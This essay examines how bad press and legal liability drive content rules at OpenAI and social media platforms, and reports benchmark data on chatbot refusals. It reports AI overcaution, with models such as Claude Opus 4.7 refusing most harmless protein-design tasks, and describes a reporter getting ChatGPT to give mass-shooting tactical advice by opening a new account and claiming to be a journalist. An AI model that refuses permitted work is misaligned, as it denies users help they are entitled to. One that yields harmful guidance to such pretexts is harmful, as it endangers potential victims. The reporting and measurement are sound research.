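OpenAI has one rule for when to report a user to the police and another for what ChatGPT should refuse to answer. The Tumbler Ridge scandal was mainly about the reporting rule. Stricter refusals would not have warned anyone in the town, and they might have made a warning less likely, because a user whose chats keep ending has less opportunity to reveal a plan.

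The February letter therefore dealt almost entirely with detection and reporting. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds at which automated systems flag violence. She also promised to direct users in distress to local helplines. She did not propose that ChatGPT stop answering any particular kind of question.

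O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had already eased its criteria for contacting the police "several months ago", with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before the company can treat a threat as imminent. She added that OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025 if these criteria had been in place when it found the account.

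If that is accurate, OpenAI changed its reporting rule before the shooting and before any newspaper had heard of the account, which would be good evidence that risk assessment prompted the change. But the claim is hard to check, because Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked for the date of the change. O'Leary also did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have led the company to contact the police before February.

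OpenAI reported more than 200 users to the authorities between July and September 2026. It gave no figure for any earlier quarter (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), so nobody outside the company can tell how much the eased reporting criteria increased the number.

### Did public relations staff overrule the investigators?

In a direct allegation about motive, the plaintiffs in the September complaints say that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the Canadian police about the account, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled them. They name Chris Lehane, the head of that team, and allege that Altman approved the decision.

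*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes one complaint that makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase plaintiffs use when they think something is true but can't yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision. He said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part.

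Kwon's denial is specific enough that internal emails could disprove it, and he knows the plaintiffs' lawyers will ask for them. That gives it some weight, though he is also defending his own department. The two sides disagree less about the earlier report that some employees wanted to call the police and managers decided against it. The managers may have wanted to protect users' privacy, feared headlines about a chatbot that informs on its users, or thought the threat was not imminent.

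The plaintiffs claim that fear of bad publicity kept OpenAI from calling the police in 2025. Even if they are right, that would not explain why OpenAI restricted answers in 2026.

### Why the limits came in October

The Wall Street Journal's story is a much better explanation for OpenAI's February letter to Solomon than for the October limits. OpenAI sent the letter within a week of the story and addressed what the newspaper had reported. The limits came eight months later and dealt with a different issue.

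Other reports did concern answers from ChatGPT or its rivals. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published tests in which most chatbots gave guidance on weapons, tactics and targets, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. On 14 April a Mother Jones reporter who had covered mass shootings for 14 years posed as someone preparing for one. ChatGPT resisted at first, but when he opened a new account it gave him encouragement and tactical advice over about 20 minutes. When it declined a question, he said he was a journalist doing research, and it answered.

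In that last failure, the reporter asked how someone might carry out a future attack, which OpenAI's rules already barred ChatGPT from explaining, whatever the user's purpose. OpenAI's phrase "reason for asking" fits the failure well, but restricting answers about history would do little to make ChatGPT follow a rule it already had. The announcement also came more than five months after the article, so it is unlikely to have been a quick reaction to bad press.

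The Florida lawsuit matches the October limits more closely. The families allege that ChatGPT advised the gunman on choosing a weapon, timing, and how to maximise casualties and media attention, according to OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Aided Florida Mass Shooter* (2026). Europa Press' *ChatGPT limitará la información que ofrece sobre ataques masivos* (2026) reports that the limits cover attackers' weapons and comparisons of harm that OpenAI says could increase an attacker's notoriety. The Florida case therefore probably influenced the limits, but OpenAI could have been worried about the lawsuit, another shooting, or both.

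OpenAI's earlier conduct helps to separate these motives. The company identified the suspect's account in April 2025. A year later, in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), it still aimed to let people ask neutral questions about violence for "factual, historical, educational, or preventive reasons", withholding only detailed operational instructions. It narrowed that permission after the families sued. If the conversations alone had persuaded OpenAI that accounts of past attacks were dangerous, it could have acted more than a year earlier.

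However, hundreds of cases serious enough for the police would show a pattern, even if one gunman's chat history looked like an exception. OpenAI's investigators had far more to read by October 2026 than in the spring of 2025. The company has promised a report in early 2027 with anonymised examples and data on violence. If it shows that people who went on to threaten others had often asked for reconstructions of earlier attacks, the case for risk assessment as the explanation would be much stronger.

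The date of the announcement is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI faced so many lawsuits in 2026 that almost any day in the autumn would have come soon after one. But OpenAI announced the limits before they were ready, which makes more sense if it wanted judges, politicians or parents to hear about them. Those groups had particular reason to notice the limits for teenagers. The states' complaints concentrated on young users, and on 7 October Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk" after testing more than 4,000 prompts. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI disputed the findings.

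Tightening the rules also added little legal risk for OpenAI, because American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent or its product defective.

On this evidence, liability best explains when OpenAI acted and the limits it set for teenagers. It explains less completely the limits on adults, which cover a whole class of attacks and apparently apply in every country. The press also mattered, mainly because lawyers used its reporting. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a web page by Edelson, the law firm now leading the Tumbler Ridge cases, relied on the Journal's report and invited victims' families to get in touch.

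### Do detailed accounts of attacks inspire imitators?

How far OpenAI can defend the adult limits as a safety measure depends largely on whether learning about one attack makes another more likely.

Researchers disagree about whether one mass killing makes others more likely. In 2015 Sherry Towers and four colleagues used a statistical model of contagion to study mass killings in the United States. They estimated that each mass killing with guns led to at least 0.3 more on average, and that the higher risk lasted about 13 days. For school shootings the figure was at least 0.22. In 2018 Adam Lankford, a criminologist, and Sara Tomek examined mass killings from 2006 to 2013 and found no clear evidence of short-term contagion. Mass killings are rare, so a few that fall close together by chance can look like a pattern.

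Neither study tests OpenAI's rule directly, because both looked at when attacks happened, not at what the attackers had read. The mere news of an attack can also inspire another, and ChatGPT may still report that news. The evidence on suicide is better, since deaths by a particular method rise after news reports that name it. But suicide is far more common than mass murder, and people may not imitate the two in the same way.

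Case histories also show that some attackers have studied earlier attackers closely, and that many film themselves because they want to be famous. The Mother Jones reporter based his test on hundreds of cases, and he had his simulated attacker choose a rifle because an earlier gunman had used a similar one. A reconstruction could therefore plausibly appeal to a small number of dangerous people, though this evidence doesn't show that it would lead them to act.

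OpenAI's argument about notoriety applies better to newspapers than to chatbots. A front page that ranks killers by number of victims makes them famous among millions of readers who weren't looking for the ranking, while ChatGPT gives it to one person who already wanted it. The danger is that this person may be working out how many people he would have to kill to be remembered, and a private answer could matter a great deal to him.

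The case for withholding details about weapons is stronger. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of skill has prevented more mass-casualty attacks than a lack of motivation has. If so, an account of how an attacker got his weapons past the checks is more dangerous than a comparison of death tolls, because it can help someone who has already decided to kill. Much of this information is in court records and official inquiries, so withholding it only hinders people who would not have found it or put it together without help.

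Ending chats may be the riskiest of the new measures. A threat assessment expert who reviewed the Mother Jones test said that young attackers are often very unsure about going through with it. He said someone needs to ask them what is wrong and encourage them to tell an adult, though he saw no evidence that chatbots could yet do this adequately. A chatbot can't do this at all once it has ended the chat. Anthropic, by contrast, told Claude not to end chats with users who might be about to harm someone. OpenAI says it is working with experts in mental health and violence prevention. The effect of its new measure will depend largely on what ChatGPT writes before it ends the chat.

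### Who loses useful answers?

A historian writing about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing has to explain how the bombers got their materials, because much of the trial was about that. A researcher studying whether limits on magazine size save lives has to compare death tolls by weapon. OpenAI's rule is meant to withhold both kinds of information. A reporter covering a new shooting may need to check a politician's claim that it was the worst in 20 years. ChatGPT may still answer the reporter, because OpenAI restricted only "detailed" comparisons.

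The limits could also hinder people trying to prevent attacks. A head teacher planning for emergencies can ask about warning signs, but may not learn how an earlier attacker got through a locked door. It is unclear how old an attack has to be before it counts as history, or whether ChatGPT will summarise an official inquiry report that the user has uploaded, although the Model Spec generally favours summarising text the user already has.

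OpenAI has a sensible reason for ignoring what users say about their purpose. If it made an exception for journalists without checking, anyone could use it by claiming to be one, as the Mother Jones test showed. But companies can check some claims. An adult whom OpenAI's age-prediction system mistakes for a teenager can prove his age through an outside firm, and Anthropic lets some cybersecurity and life science users apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI has announced no similar arrangement for historians or people who study violence, though they would probably be a small group and fairly easy to verify through a university or newspaper.

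## How did social media rules change under scandal and under legal liability?

ChatGPT is only four years old, and most changes in what it refuses, including the limits on weapons and past attacks, happened under several pressures at once. Social media companies have been deciding what people may post for about twenty years, long enough for researchers to compare hundreds of rule changes with the news coverage that came before them. Lawmakers have also changed these companies' liability on known dates, which makes it easier to isolate liability's effect.

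### Bad press and 252 rule changes

In 2024 Nahema Marchal and six colleagues published a study of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. They collected 19,560 articles about the three companies from 26 American and British news outlets, covering 2005 to the start of 2021. Software trained on hand-labelled examples classified 34% of the articles as negative, and most of those criticised Facebook. The researchers also used an archive of old web pages to identify 252 substantial changes to the companies' published rules: 126 at Facebook, 90 at Twitter and 36 at YouTube.

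Marchal and her colleagues expected criticism to build up over time, since one hostile article rarely makes a large company change its rules. Their model therefore adds up all negative coverage since the company's last rule change.

They report the result as a hazard ratio. The hazard is roughly the chance that a company changes its rules in a given week, if it hasn't done so since the previous change. A hazard ratio compares that chance in two otherwise identical situations, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio for negative coverage was 1.06, so each extra unit of accumulated criticism went with a 6% higher chance of a rule change. If the chance would otherwise have been 10%, one extra unit would raise it to 10.6%, and ten would raise it to about 18% because the effect compounds.

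The link between criticism and rule changes was strongest in the first three months after a company's previous rule change and lasted until about week 32. After that, more criticism was associated with a lower chance of change, though this estimate was less certain. Perhaps a company that has just rewritten its rules is still correcting them, and critics point out where the rules fail.

Each unit of news about regulatory action against a company was associated with a 13% lower chance of a rule change (a ratio of 0.87). If a rival had changed its rules in the same period, the chance was 32% lower (0.68). The second result is surprising if companies copy each other, but it may partly reflect the length of the gap between one company's changes, since a longer gap gives rivals more time to act.

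The study counted news articles about regulation, which is a poor measure of liability, so the 0.87 doesn't show that companies ignore the law. The count includes stories about Senate hearings, which can't impose fines, but leaves out confidential settlements. A company may also put off a revision until it knows what a new law will require.

The study is observational, so it can't prove that bad press caused the changes. It also counts all changes equally, whether they reword a privacy notice or ban hate speech, and whether they loosen or tighten the rules. For YouTube, the data cover only the terms of service and the privacy policy, not the community guidelines, which govern what people may post. Criticism of a company's policies had no stronger effect than criticism in general. The researchers found no sign that rule changes led to bad press in the following four weeks.

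The study is good evidence that sustained criticism makes a company more likely to change something, but it can't show that the company changed the thing it was criticised for. It also fits the finding in *RealHarm* that most individual chatbot embarrassments led to no visible change.

Klonick, in *The New Governors*, describes in more detail how the rules change, using internal documents and interviews with people who designed and ran these systems. Facebook constantly revised its internal standards, and a new version might adjust the rules on bodily fluids, credible threats and Kurdish flags. Klonick identifies four outside influences on these revisions: governments, the media, civil society groups and the users who report or appeal against posts.

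In her view, media coverage alone plays no major role in changing the rules. It has more effect when many users organise around a complaint, as breastfeeding mothers did after Facebook deleted their photographs, or when a public figure gets involved. The two accounts are compatible, since a company that gets months of bad coverage has usually also annoyed organised users or a politician.

### An exception for one photograph

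Ananny and Gillespie, in *Public Platforms*, use the term "public shocks" for incidents that draw enough visible criticism to challenge how a platform works and press its owners to change. Their main example is Uber, whose software raised fares in New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Uber suspended the increases after an outcry. In 2014 it agreed with New York's attorney general to cap fares in emergencies, and it applied the cap across the United States but not abroad. That December, people fleeing a gunman in Sydney faced fares of up to four times the normal rate, and Uber had to apologise again.

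Ananny and Gillespie describe a cycle in which a shock leads to an outcry, which leads to an exception. The exception covers certain circumstances and leaves the ordinary rule in place. The company usually writes the exception and can quietly undo it later.

In 2016, the Norwegian author Tom Egeland posted on Facebook Nick Ut's Vietnam War photograph of nine-year-old Kim Phuc running naked down a road after a napalm attack. Facebook removed the picture for breaking its nudity rules and suspended his account. It removed the picture again when the newspaper Aftenposten reported on the case, and again when Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, posted it. Aftenposten's editor printed an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg on the front page.

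Facebook reversed its decision on 9 September. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2016), it recognised "the history and global importance of this image" and promised to restore the copies it had removed. DW's *Facebook reverses 'napalm girl' decision* (2016) quotes Facebook's reasoning that the value of sharing an iconic image outweighed the value of protecting people by removing it.

Facebook could have made that judgement years earlier. Klonick, who consulted a former head of content policy at Facebook, thinks the company had probably removed the photograph thousands of times before. As far as she knows, none of the people who had posted it earlier was a famous author, a newspaper editor or a head of government, and Facebook restored none of their copies. The company had learned nothing new about the picture, so this is a fairly clear case of bad press changing a rule.

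Facebook soon widened the exception it had made for a war photograph. By the end of October, its policy staff had written that they would allow posts people found newsworthy or important to the public interest, even if the posts broke the company's rules (Fortune, 2016). At the time, some employees were protesting that Facebook had left up posts by Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, that violated its ban on hate speech. The wider exception could also protect politicians' posts.

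In 2019 Facebook went further and said it would treat politicians' posts as newsworthy by default. It dropped that presumption in June 2021, five months after suspending Trump over the Capitol riot. A second scandal had thus narrowed an exception that an earlier one had helped to create less than five years before.

### Advertisers leave YouTube

YouTube's case began in March 2017, when The Times of London showed that advertisements were appearing beside videos by the American white supremacist David Duke and a homophobic preacher. AT&T, Verizon and Enterprise Rent-A-Car were among the brands that pulled back their advertising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google steps up its fight against extremist and inflammatory videos* (2017).

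Fortune (2017) reports that Google, which owns YouTube, began a review on a Friday, apologised the following Monday and announced new policies on the Tuesday. In the announcement, *Expanded safeguards for advertisers*, Google's chief business officer, Schindler (2017), promised to remove advertisements from more videos that attacked people over their race, religion or gender. Google also changed the default settings so that advertisements would avoid "potentially objectionable content" unless a brand chose otherwise.

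A few weeks later Schindler told an interviewer that this had "always been a small problem" and that someone had decided to draw more attention to it. Tubefilter's *YouTube Further Updates Ad Safeguards* (2017) adds Google's figure that extremist videos accounted for less than one in a thousand of the affected companies' ad impressions. If Schindler meant what he said, Google's estimate of the risk had barely changed. Ignoring the risk had become more expensive because advertisers were leaving.

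The new rules affected many video makers who were not extremists. By December, the crackdown had inadvertently cost some video makers as much as 80% of their monthly sales, according to *YouTube Advertising Crackdown Puts Some Creators Out of Work* (Davies, 2017). In January 2018 YouTube again tightened the conditions for earning advertising money, which excluded many small channels. Caplan and Gillespie, in *Tiered Governance and Demonetization*, studied complaints that video makers had posted on YouTube about these increasingly cautious rules.

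Dunna, Keith and colleagues (2022) measured how the system worked three years after the boycott in *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain*. Between July and September 2020, they checked newly published videos for ads at least every two hours, deliberately including many controversial channels. Only 0.48% of the videos lost their ads after publication, including some that later got them back. Smaller channels lost ads more often and sooner, and took longer to get them back. On average, a channel's views grew 11.8 percentage points less after YouTube withdrew ads from one of its videos.

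The 0.48% figure probably understates how much the rules restricted video makers. They could upload a video privately, see how YouTube's software classified it and cut the offending part before publishing. Others presumably avoided subjects such as suicide altogether, and a count of published videos leaves out the videos they didn't make.

YouTube has since relaxed many of these rules, though slowly, according to its changelog, *Upcoming and recent ad guideline updates*. In April 2021 it allowed full advertising on more news and educational videos about drugs, violence involving the police and other sensitive events, citing input from creators and advertisers. In September 2023 it did the same for non-graphic discussions of abortion and adult sexual abuse. In January 2026 it extended this to dramatised treatments of such subjects, including domestic abuse and self-harm, as Jamaica Gleaner's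 *YouTube relaxes monetisation policy on videos with controversial content* (2026) reported. Advertising on videos about child abuse and eating disorders remains restricted.

YouTube tightened its rules on swearing and then loosened them. In November 2022 it decided that a video with any profanity in its first seven seconds might earn nothing from advertisements. Four months later it allowed such videos limited earnings, and in July 2025 it allowed them full earnings, even for strong language.

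YouTube introduced its first restrictions within days of the boycott and was still removing parts of them almost nine years later. One reason may be that advertisers who wanted strict rules could threaten to leave together, while each video maker who lost money had little influence alone. Google's pause on pictures of people in Gemini was similar but lasted only six months, perhaps because the customers who wanted the pictures were paying for them.

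### Meta decides to remove less

After the 2016 American election, newspapers accused Facebook of spreading false stories that might have helped Trump. That December, the company began paying outside organisations to check facts. It put warnings on posts they rated false and showed those posts to fewer people.

On 7 January 2025, thirteen days before Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. It replaced the fact-checkers with notes written by users and loosened its rules on immigration and gender. It also stopped using automated filters to look for less serious violations and instead waited for someone to report them. Zuckerberg admitted that Meta would catch "less bad stuff" but said it would also delete fewer innocent people's posts.

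Meta had some evidence for the change. It said that in December 2024 it removed millions of posts a day, less than 1% of what people posted, and that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes.

But the error rate doesn't explain why Meta changed its policy when it did, because its filters had presumably been making such mistakes for years. Axios' *Zuckerberg and Meta say good riddance to fact-checking* (2025) suggests other motives. Moderation is expensive and pleases nobody, and Meta would rather focus on getting people to use its products and see more advertisements. It also faced a trial in April over the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to undo its purchase of Instagram and WhatsApp. Axios describes the new policy as one of many efforts to win over an administration that openly rewarded its friends.

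Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with the previous quarter. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of what people viewed on Facebook, and violent or graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. These are Meta's own estimates, and the company wanted the policy to look successful. They still illustrate the tradeoff between the two kinds of error unusually well, because Meta reduced one and the other rose slightly.

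Press criticism after 2016 helped to create Meta's fact-checking programme, which lasted eight years. Many journalists criticised Meta for ending it, but Meta didn't bring it back. Bad press seems to work best when it threatens something a company needs, such as advertisers in 2017. In 2025, the new administration's goodwill probably mattered more to Meta than newspapers' approval.

### Why a liable platform removes too much

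Suppose a woman posts that a restaurant gave her food poisoning. The restaurant tells the website that this is false and threatens to sue. The website estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a case that would cost $10,000, so leaving the post up has an expected cost of $10. The post earns the website a fraction of a cent, so the website deletes it. If the woman had faced the same expected cost, she might have decided that warning other people was worth it.

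Lawyers call this collateral censorship. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, argues that it happens because a website gains much less from a post than the author does, so the same liability makes the website remove posts that the author would have been willing to defend. Authors who fear a lawsuit may also keep quiet, but if that is undesirable, Wu argues, lawmakers should change defamation law itself. Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, adds that a platform can survive losing a few users but may not survive repeated liability for what strangers write.

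Early American cases showed that liability could also discourage companies from moderating. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe, an online service, was not liable for defamation on its forums, partly because it didn't review what people posted. Four years later another court held its competitor Prodigy liable as a publisher because it deleted some posts. As Klonick explains, the two rulings together gave companies a strong reason not to moderate at all. Anthropic later faced a similar problem when music publishers used its filter for song lyrics as evidence against it.

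Congress passed Section 230 partly to solve this problem. In the 1997 AOL case, a federal appeals court ruled that the law protected a website even after someone had complained about a post. The court reasoned that otherwise a website would have to investigate every complaint and make a legal judgement quickly, and the easiest response would be to delete whatever anyone objected to.

Section 230 doesn't cover copyright or federal crimes, and it doesn't apply in Germany. Researchers can use those gaps to test whether platforms remove as much lawful speech as the theory predicts.

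### Copyright notices

Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website that hosts users' files isn't liable for damages over their copyright infringements if it promptly removes a file when the copyright owner sends a valid notice. The user can send a counter-notice, and the website can then restore the file after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner sues. A website risks large damages if it ignores a valid notice but almost nothing if it removes a lawful file.

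In 2016 Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield published a study of more than 108 million copyright removal requests from a six-month period. Most were automated and asked Google to remove links from its search results. In a random sample that the researchers checked by hand, about 4% of requests targeted material that didn't match the work allegedly copied, which suggests about 4.5 million such requests in the whole set. Another 28% or so raised other doubts, such as possible fair use or a notice that didn't properly identify the material.

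These figures cover what copyright owners requested, not what Google removed, but they show how much a website would wrongly delete if it obeyed every notice. Some companies the researchers interviewed said they removed material when they were unsure whether it infringed, because they feared having to pay damages. Users rarely sent counter-notices.

In 2004, researchers at the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom tested how internet providers handled copyright complaints under a similar European rule. They posted an 1871 text by the writer Multatuli, who died in 1887, on websites hosted by ten providers. They then complained from a free email account in the name of an invented copyright society. Seven providers removed the text, although its copyright had expired decades earlier. The sample is tiny, but these removals were clearly unnecessary.

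Anthropic's ban on reciting poems from 1930 is a close equivalent. In both cases the company could have checked the date but had no legal incentive to do so.

### Craigslist closes its personal ads

FOSTA, a 2018 US law, removed part of Section 230's protection for websites that help people sell sex or traffic others for it. The law also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

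The Senate passed the bill on 21 March. Within two days, Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, closed its whole personals section in the United States, although the president had not yet signed the bill. Most of its users were presumably looking for a date, which was legal. Craigslist said it couldn't take the risk "without jeopardizing all our other services". Reddit banned several forums in the same week, including one for escorts.

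Craigslist's personal ads were free, so they earned the company little, and checking each one for coded offers of sex would have cost more than closing the section. Character.AI made a similar choice when it excluded minors from open-ended chat, though it also had evidence that the chats might harm them.

In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that prosecutors had brought only one case under the new law's criminal provision in almost three years. No court had awarded damages to a victim under it. So Craigslist was reacting to the possibility of a ruinous case rather than actual enforcement. In 2023 a federal appeals court interpreted the law more narrowly, but Craigslist still did not reopen the section.

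FOSTA's effects on people are less certain. Hacking//Hustling, a group run by sex workers, surveyed 98 people who sold sex and worked online. In its 2020 report, 72% said their finances had become less stable after the law, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The group campaigned against FOSTA and recruited its own respondents. The survey also can't fully separate the law's effects from those of the closure of Backpage, the biggest website for such advertisements, which federal agents seized under older laws five days before the president signed FOSTA.

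### Germany's 24-hour rule

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied fully from January 2018 until new European rules largely replaced it in 2024. Large social networks had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts, such as clear incitement to hatred, within 24 hours of a complaint, and usually had seven days for less obvious cases. A company that systematically failed to handle complaints could face a fine of up to €50 million, but the law set no penalty for removing lawful posts.

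Critics predicted mass deletion, and an early example came in the first days of January, when Twitter blocked the account of the satirical magazine Titanic after it parodied a far-right politician's post about Muslims.

The companies' own figures look much less dramatic. In the first half of 2018, they reported these results for complaints under the law:

| Company | Posts reported | Posts removed or blocked | Share |
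|---|---|---|---|
| **Facebook** | 1,704 | 362 | 21% |
| **YouTube** | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27% |
| **Twitter** | 264,818 | 28,645 | 11% |

These companies left up at least 73% of the content people complained about, so they were not simply deleting whatever was reported. William Echikson and Olivia Knodt, who studied the first reports for a Brussels research institute, concluded that the law had not made platforms delete content before assessing it. An evaluation for Germany's justice ministry in 2020 also found no clear signs of excessive removal.

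The removal rates don't show how many of the deleted posts were lawful, which is a serious weakness. Facebook's complaint form was also hard to find, and in 2019 the German authorities fined the company €2 million for incompletely reporting the complaints it received. The companies first checked reported posts against their own worldwide rules, and checked them against German law only if they passed. If fear of a fine led the companies to tighten those rules, the effect wouldn't appear in these figures.

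In 2024 the Future of Free Speech, a research group that opposes many such laws, published an analysis of comments deleted from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels. Its legal experts judged 99.7% of the deleted comments on the German Facebook pages to be lawful. But the figure for Sweden, which had not passed a law like NetzDG, was about 95%, so most of these deletions would probably have happened without the law. The researchers also couldn't always tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment.

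The law seems to have reduced hate speech. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared users and places with more and less exposure to far-right content online. They found that posts about refugees became less inflammatory after the law, and that attacks on refugees fell slightly more where more people followed the far right on social media.

NetzDG may have caused less over-removal than FOSTA because it punished companies for running a bad complaints system, not for getting one post wrong. Craigslist faced criminal charges if it misjudged what its personal ads were for, while a German network faced a fine only if it kept failing. German lawmakers also gave companies a week to decide difficult cases. The effect of liability therefore depends a great deal on what triggers the penalty.

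### How far does the comparison with chatbots go?

Google and Meta had each moderated social media posts for more than a decade before their chatbots caused scandals, and both reacted much as they had to earlier scandals over posts, by changing whatever they could change quickly.

The legal comparison is weaker because a platform carries what other people write, while a model writes the answer itself. Section 230 may therefore not protect the company behind the model. Balkin and Wu both exclude such cases from collateral censorship. Balkin notes that a newspaper is legally expected to defend what its own reporters write because it has an interest in their work. On this view, an AI company that refuses to answer is censoring itself, not another speaker.

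But the economic problem that Wu describes still applies. A newspaper can earn a good deal from one important story because thousands of people read it. A chatbot company earns perhaps a few cents from explaining a drug interaction to one person, while a wrong answer could cost it millions. As with the restaurant review, the user gets most of the benefit and the company bears most of the legal risk. An AI company may therefore be as quick to refuse questions as a platform is to delete posts, even though the law regards the AI company as the author.

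Refusals also happen earlier than takedowns. A copyright notice identifies an existing file, which the website can remove without affecting anything else. A model refuses before it has produced an answer anyone could complain about, so the company must write a rule for a whole class of requests. Even OpenAI's block on the name Brian Hood, the closest equivalent to a takedown, affected everyone with that name.

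The greatest difference between social media deletions and chatbot refusals is in who notices a mistake. When Facebook deleted the napalm photograph, Egeland knew what he had posted and could tell a newspaper. The picture existed elsewhere, so anyone could see it and judge whether deleting it was absurd. A woman whose chatbot declines to explain her medication sees a polite message and closes the window, and she may not know whether a better answer was possible. If the chatbot gives a vague answer with no sign that anything was left out, she may not realise that it refused.

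Chatbot companies will probably face less of the pressure that led Facebook to make an exception. Facebook had removed the photograph from thousands of people's posts before it removed a prime minister's, and it had notified each of them. People whom a chatbot wrongly refuses have no shared image to protest about, and few will learn that others asked the same thing.

Refusals are in one respect easier to study than deletions, because anyone with access to a chatbot can send it the same thousand questions every month and record which ones it declines. Dunna and colleagues needed 50 internet addresses and constant monitoring to detect when YouTube changed a decision about a video.

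## How does each pressure affect the calibration of refusals?

Anyone who tests a chatbot's refusals has to count both harmful answers and false refusals, because a model can avoid all harmful answers by declining everything, or all false refusals by answering everything. Researchers therefore write some questions that a model should answer and others that it should decline, and count its mistakes on each.

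### How researchers count the errors

XSTest, from 2023, was the first test devoted to false refusals. According to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), it contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison. *OR-Bench* (2024) contains 80,000 prompts that models might wrongly refuse, plus 600 toxic ones to catch models that answer anything. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) note in *BioTIER* that, among the 32 models OR-Bench covered, those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

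Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six models and found that the models now answer almost everything in the older tests of false refusals. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced a successor to XSTest that counts partial refusals separately and adds longer conversations.

A company can report few false refusals while its product refuses many requests. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had "among the lowest over-refusal rates" of any recent model on harmless requests. But Opus 5 declined 64% of the tasks in *GlobeBench* (2026), which measures how well models can simulate an environment in text, not how often they refuse. All of those refusals came from Anthropic's cybersecurity restrictions. Both results can be correct because Anthropic's came from tests on other subjects, such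 as users' wellbeing, child safety and bias.

The number of refusals a tester counts also depends on how they reach the model. When a classifier flagged a question to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, an older model answered instead. Developers who connected to Fable directly got a refusal for the same question unless they had set up a fallback themselves, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains.

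### Biology questions for 52 models

Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at the biosecurity group SecureBio, built one of the more careful tests of whether models refuse too much or too little. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. The researchers asked each of 52 models every question ten times.

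Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined 96% of the dangerous questions, the most of any of the 52 models. It also answered the fewest harmless questions, 76%, while most models answered more than 98%. The harmless questions that the strictest Claude models refused were mostly close to a dangerous subject. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, declined fewer than 6% of the dangerous questions and answered nearly all the harmless ones.

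Strict models also answered some dangerous questions. On one dangerous theme, which the researchers don't name, most models answered every question. That theme accounted for more than 40% of the four strictest models' mistakes on dangerous questions. A stricter setting would have produced more false refusals on other themes without necessarily making the models refuse questions on this one.

In July 2026 the researchers repeated the test on four models they had tested a few weeks earlier. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 74% of the dangerous questions, up from 46%. The share fell from 67% to 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 80% to 68% for Grok 4.20, and stayed at 95% for Claude Opus 4.8. All four answered nearly the same share of harmless questions as before. Google's change shows that a company can reduce harmful answers without adding many false refusals.

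### One company's refusals across versions

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals across three successive versions of Claude Opus. The researchers wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three forms: one with a harmless human protein, one with a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one with a protein from a toxin or a tightly controlled pathogen. The forms were otherwise identical, so a difference in refusals should reflect the risk of the protein.

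Youden's J, which summarises the results, is the share of risky requests that a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0.

| Model | Harmless tasks refused | Intermediate tasks refused | Riskiest tasks refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
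| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.67 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.23 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless tasks as its predecessor. It could not refuse more of the riskiest tasks, because the earlier versions already refused them all. Nearly all the refusals by Claude models contained the same general explanation, a safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that a filter produced them.

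Opus 4.7 looks much better in *BioTIER*, where it answered 79% of the harmless questions. Those questions were mostly short and conceptual, while Weidener and colleagues asked for step-by-step plans for designing proteins on a computer. They also counted every refusal of a risky task as correct, although those tasks came with a legitimate research purpose. They work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had run into such refusals in practice, so they had reason to look for false ones.

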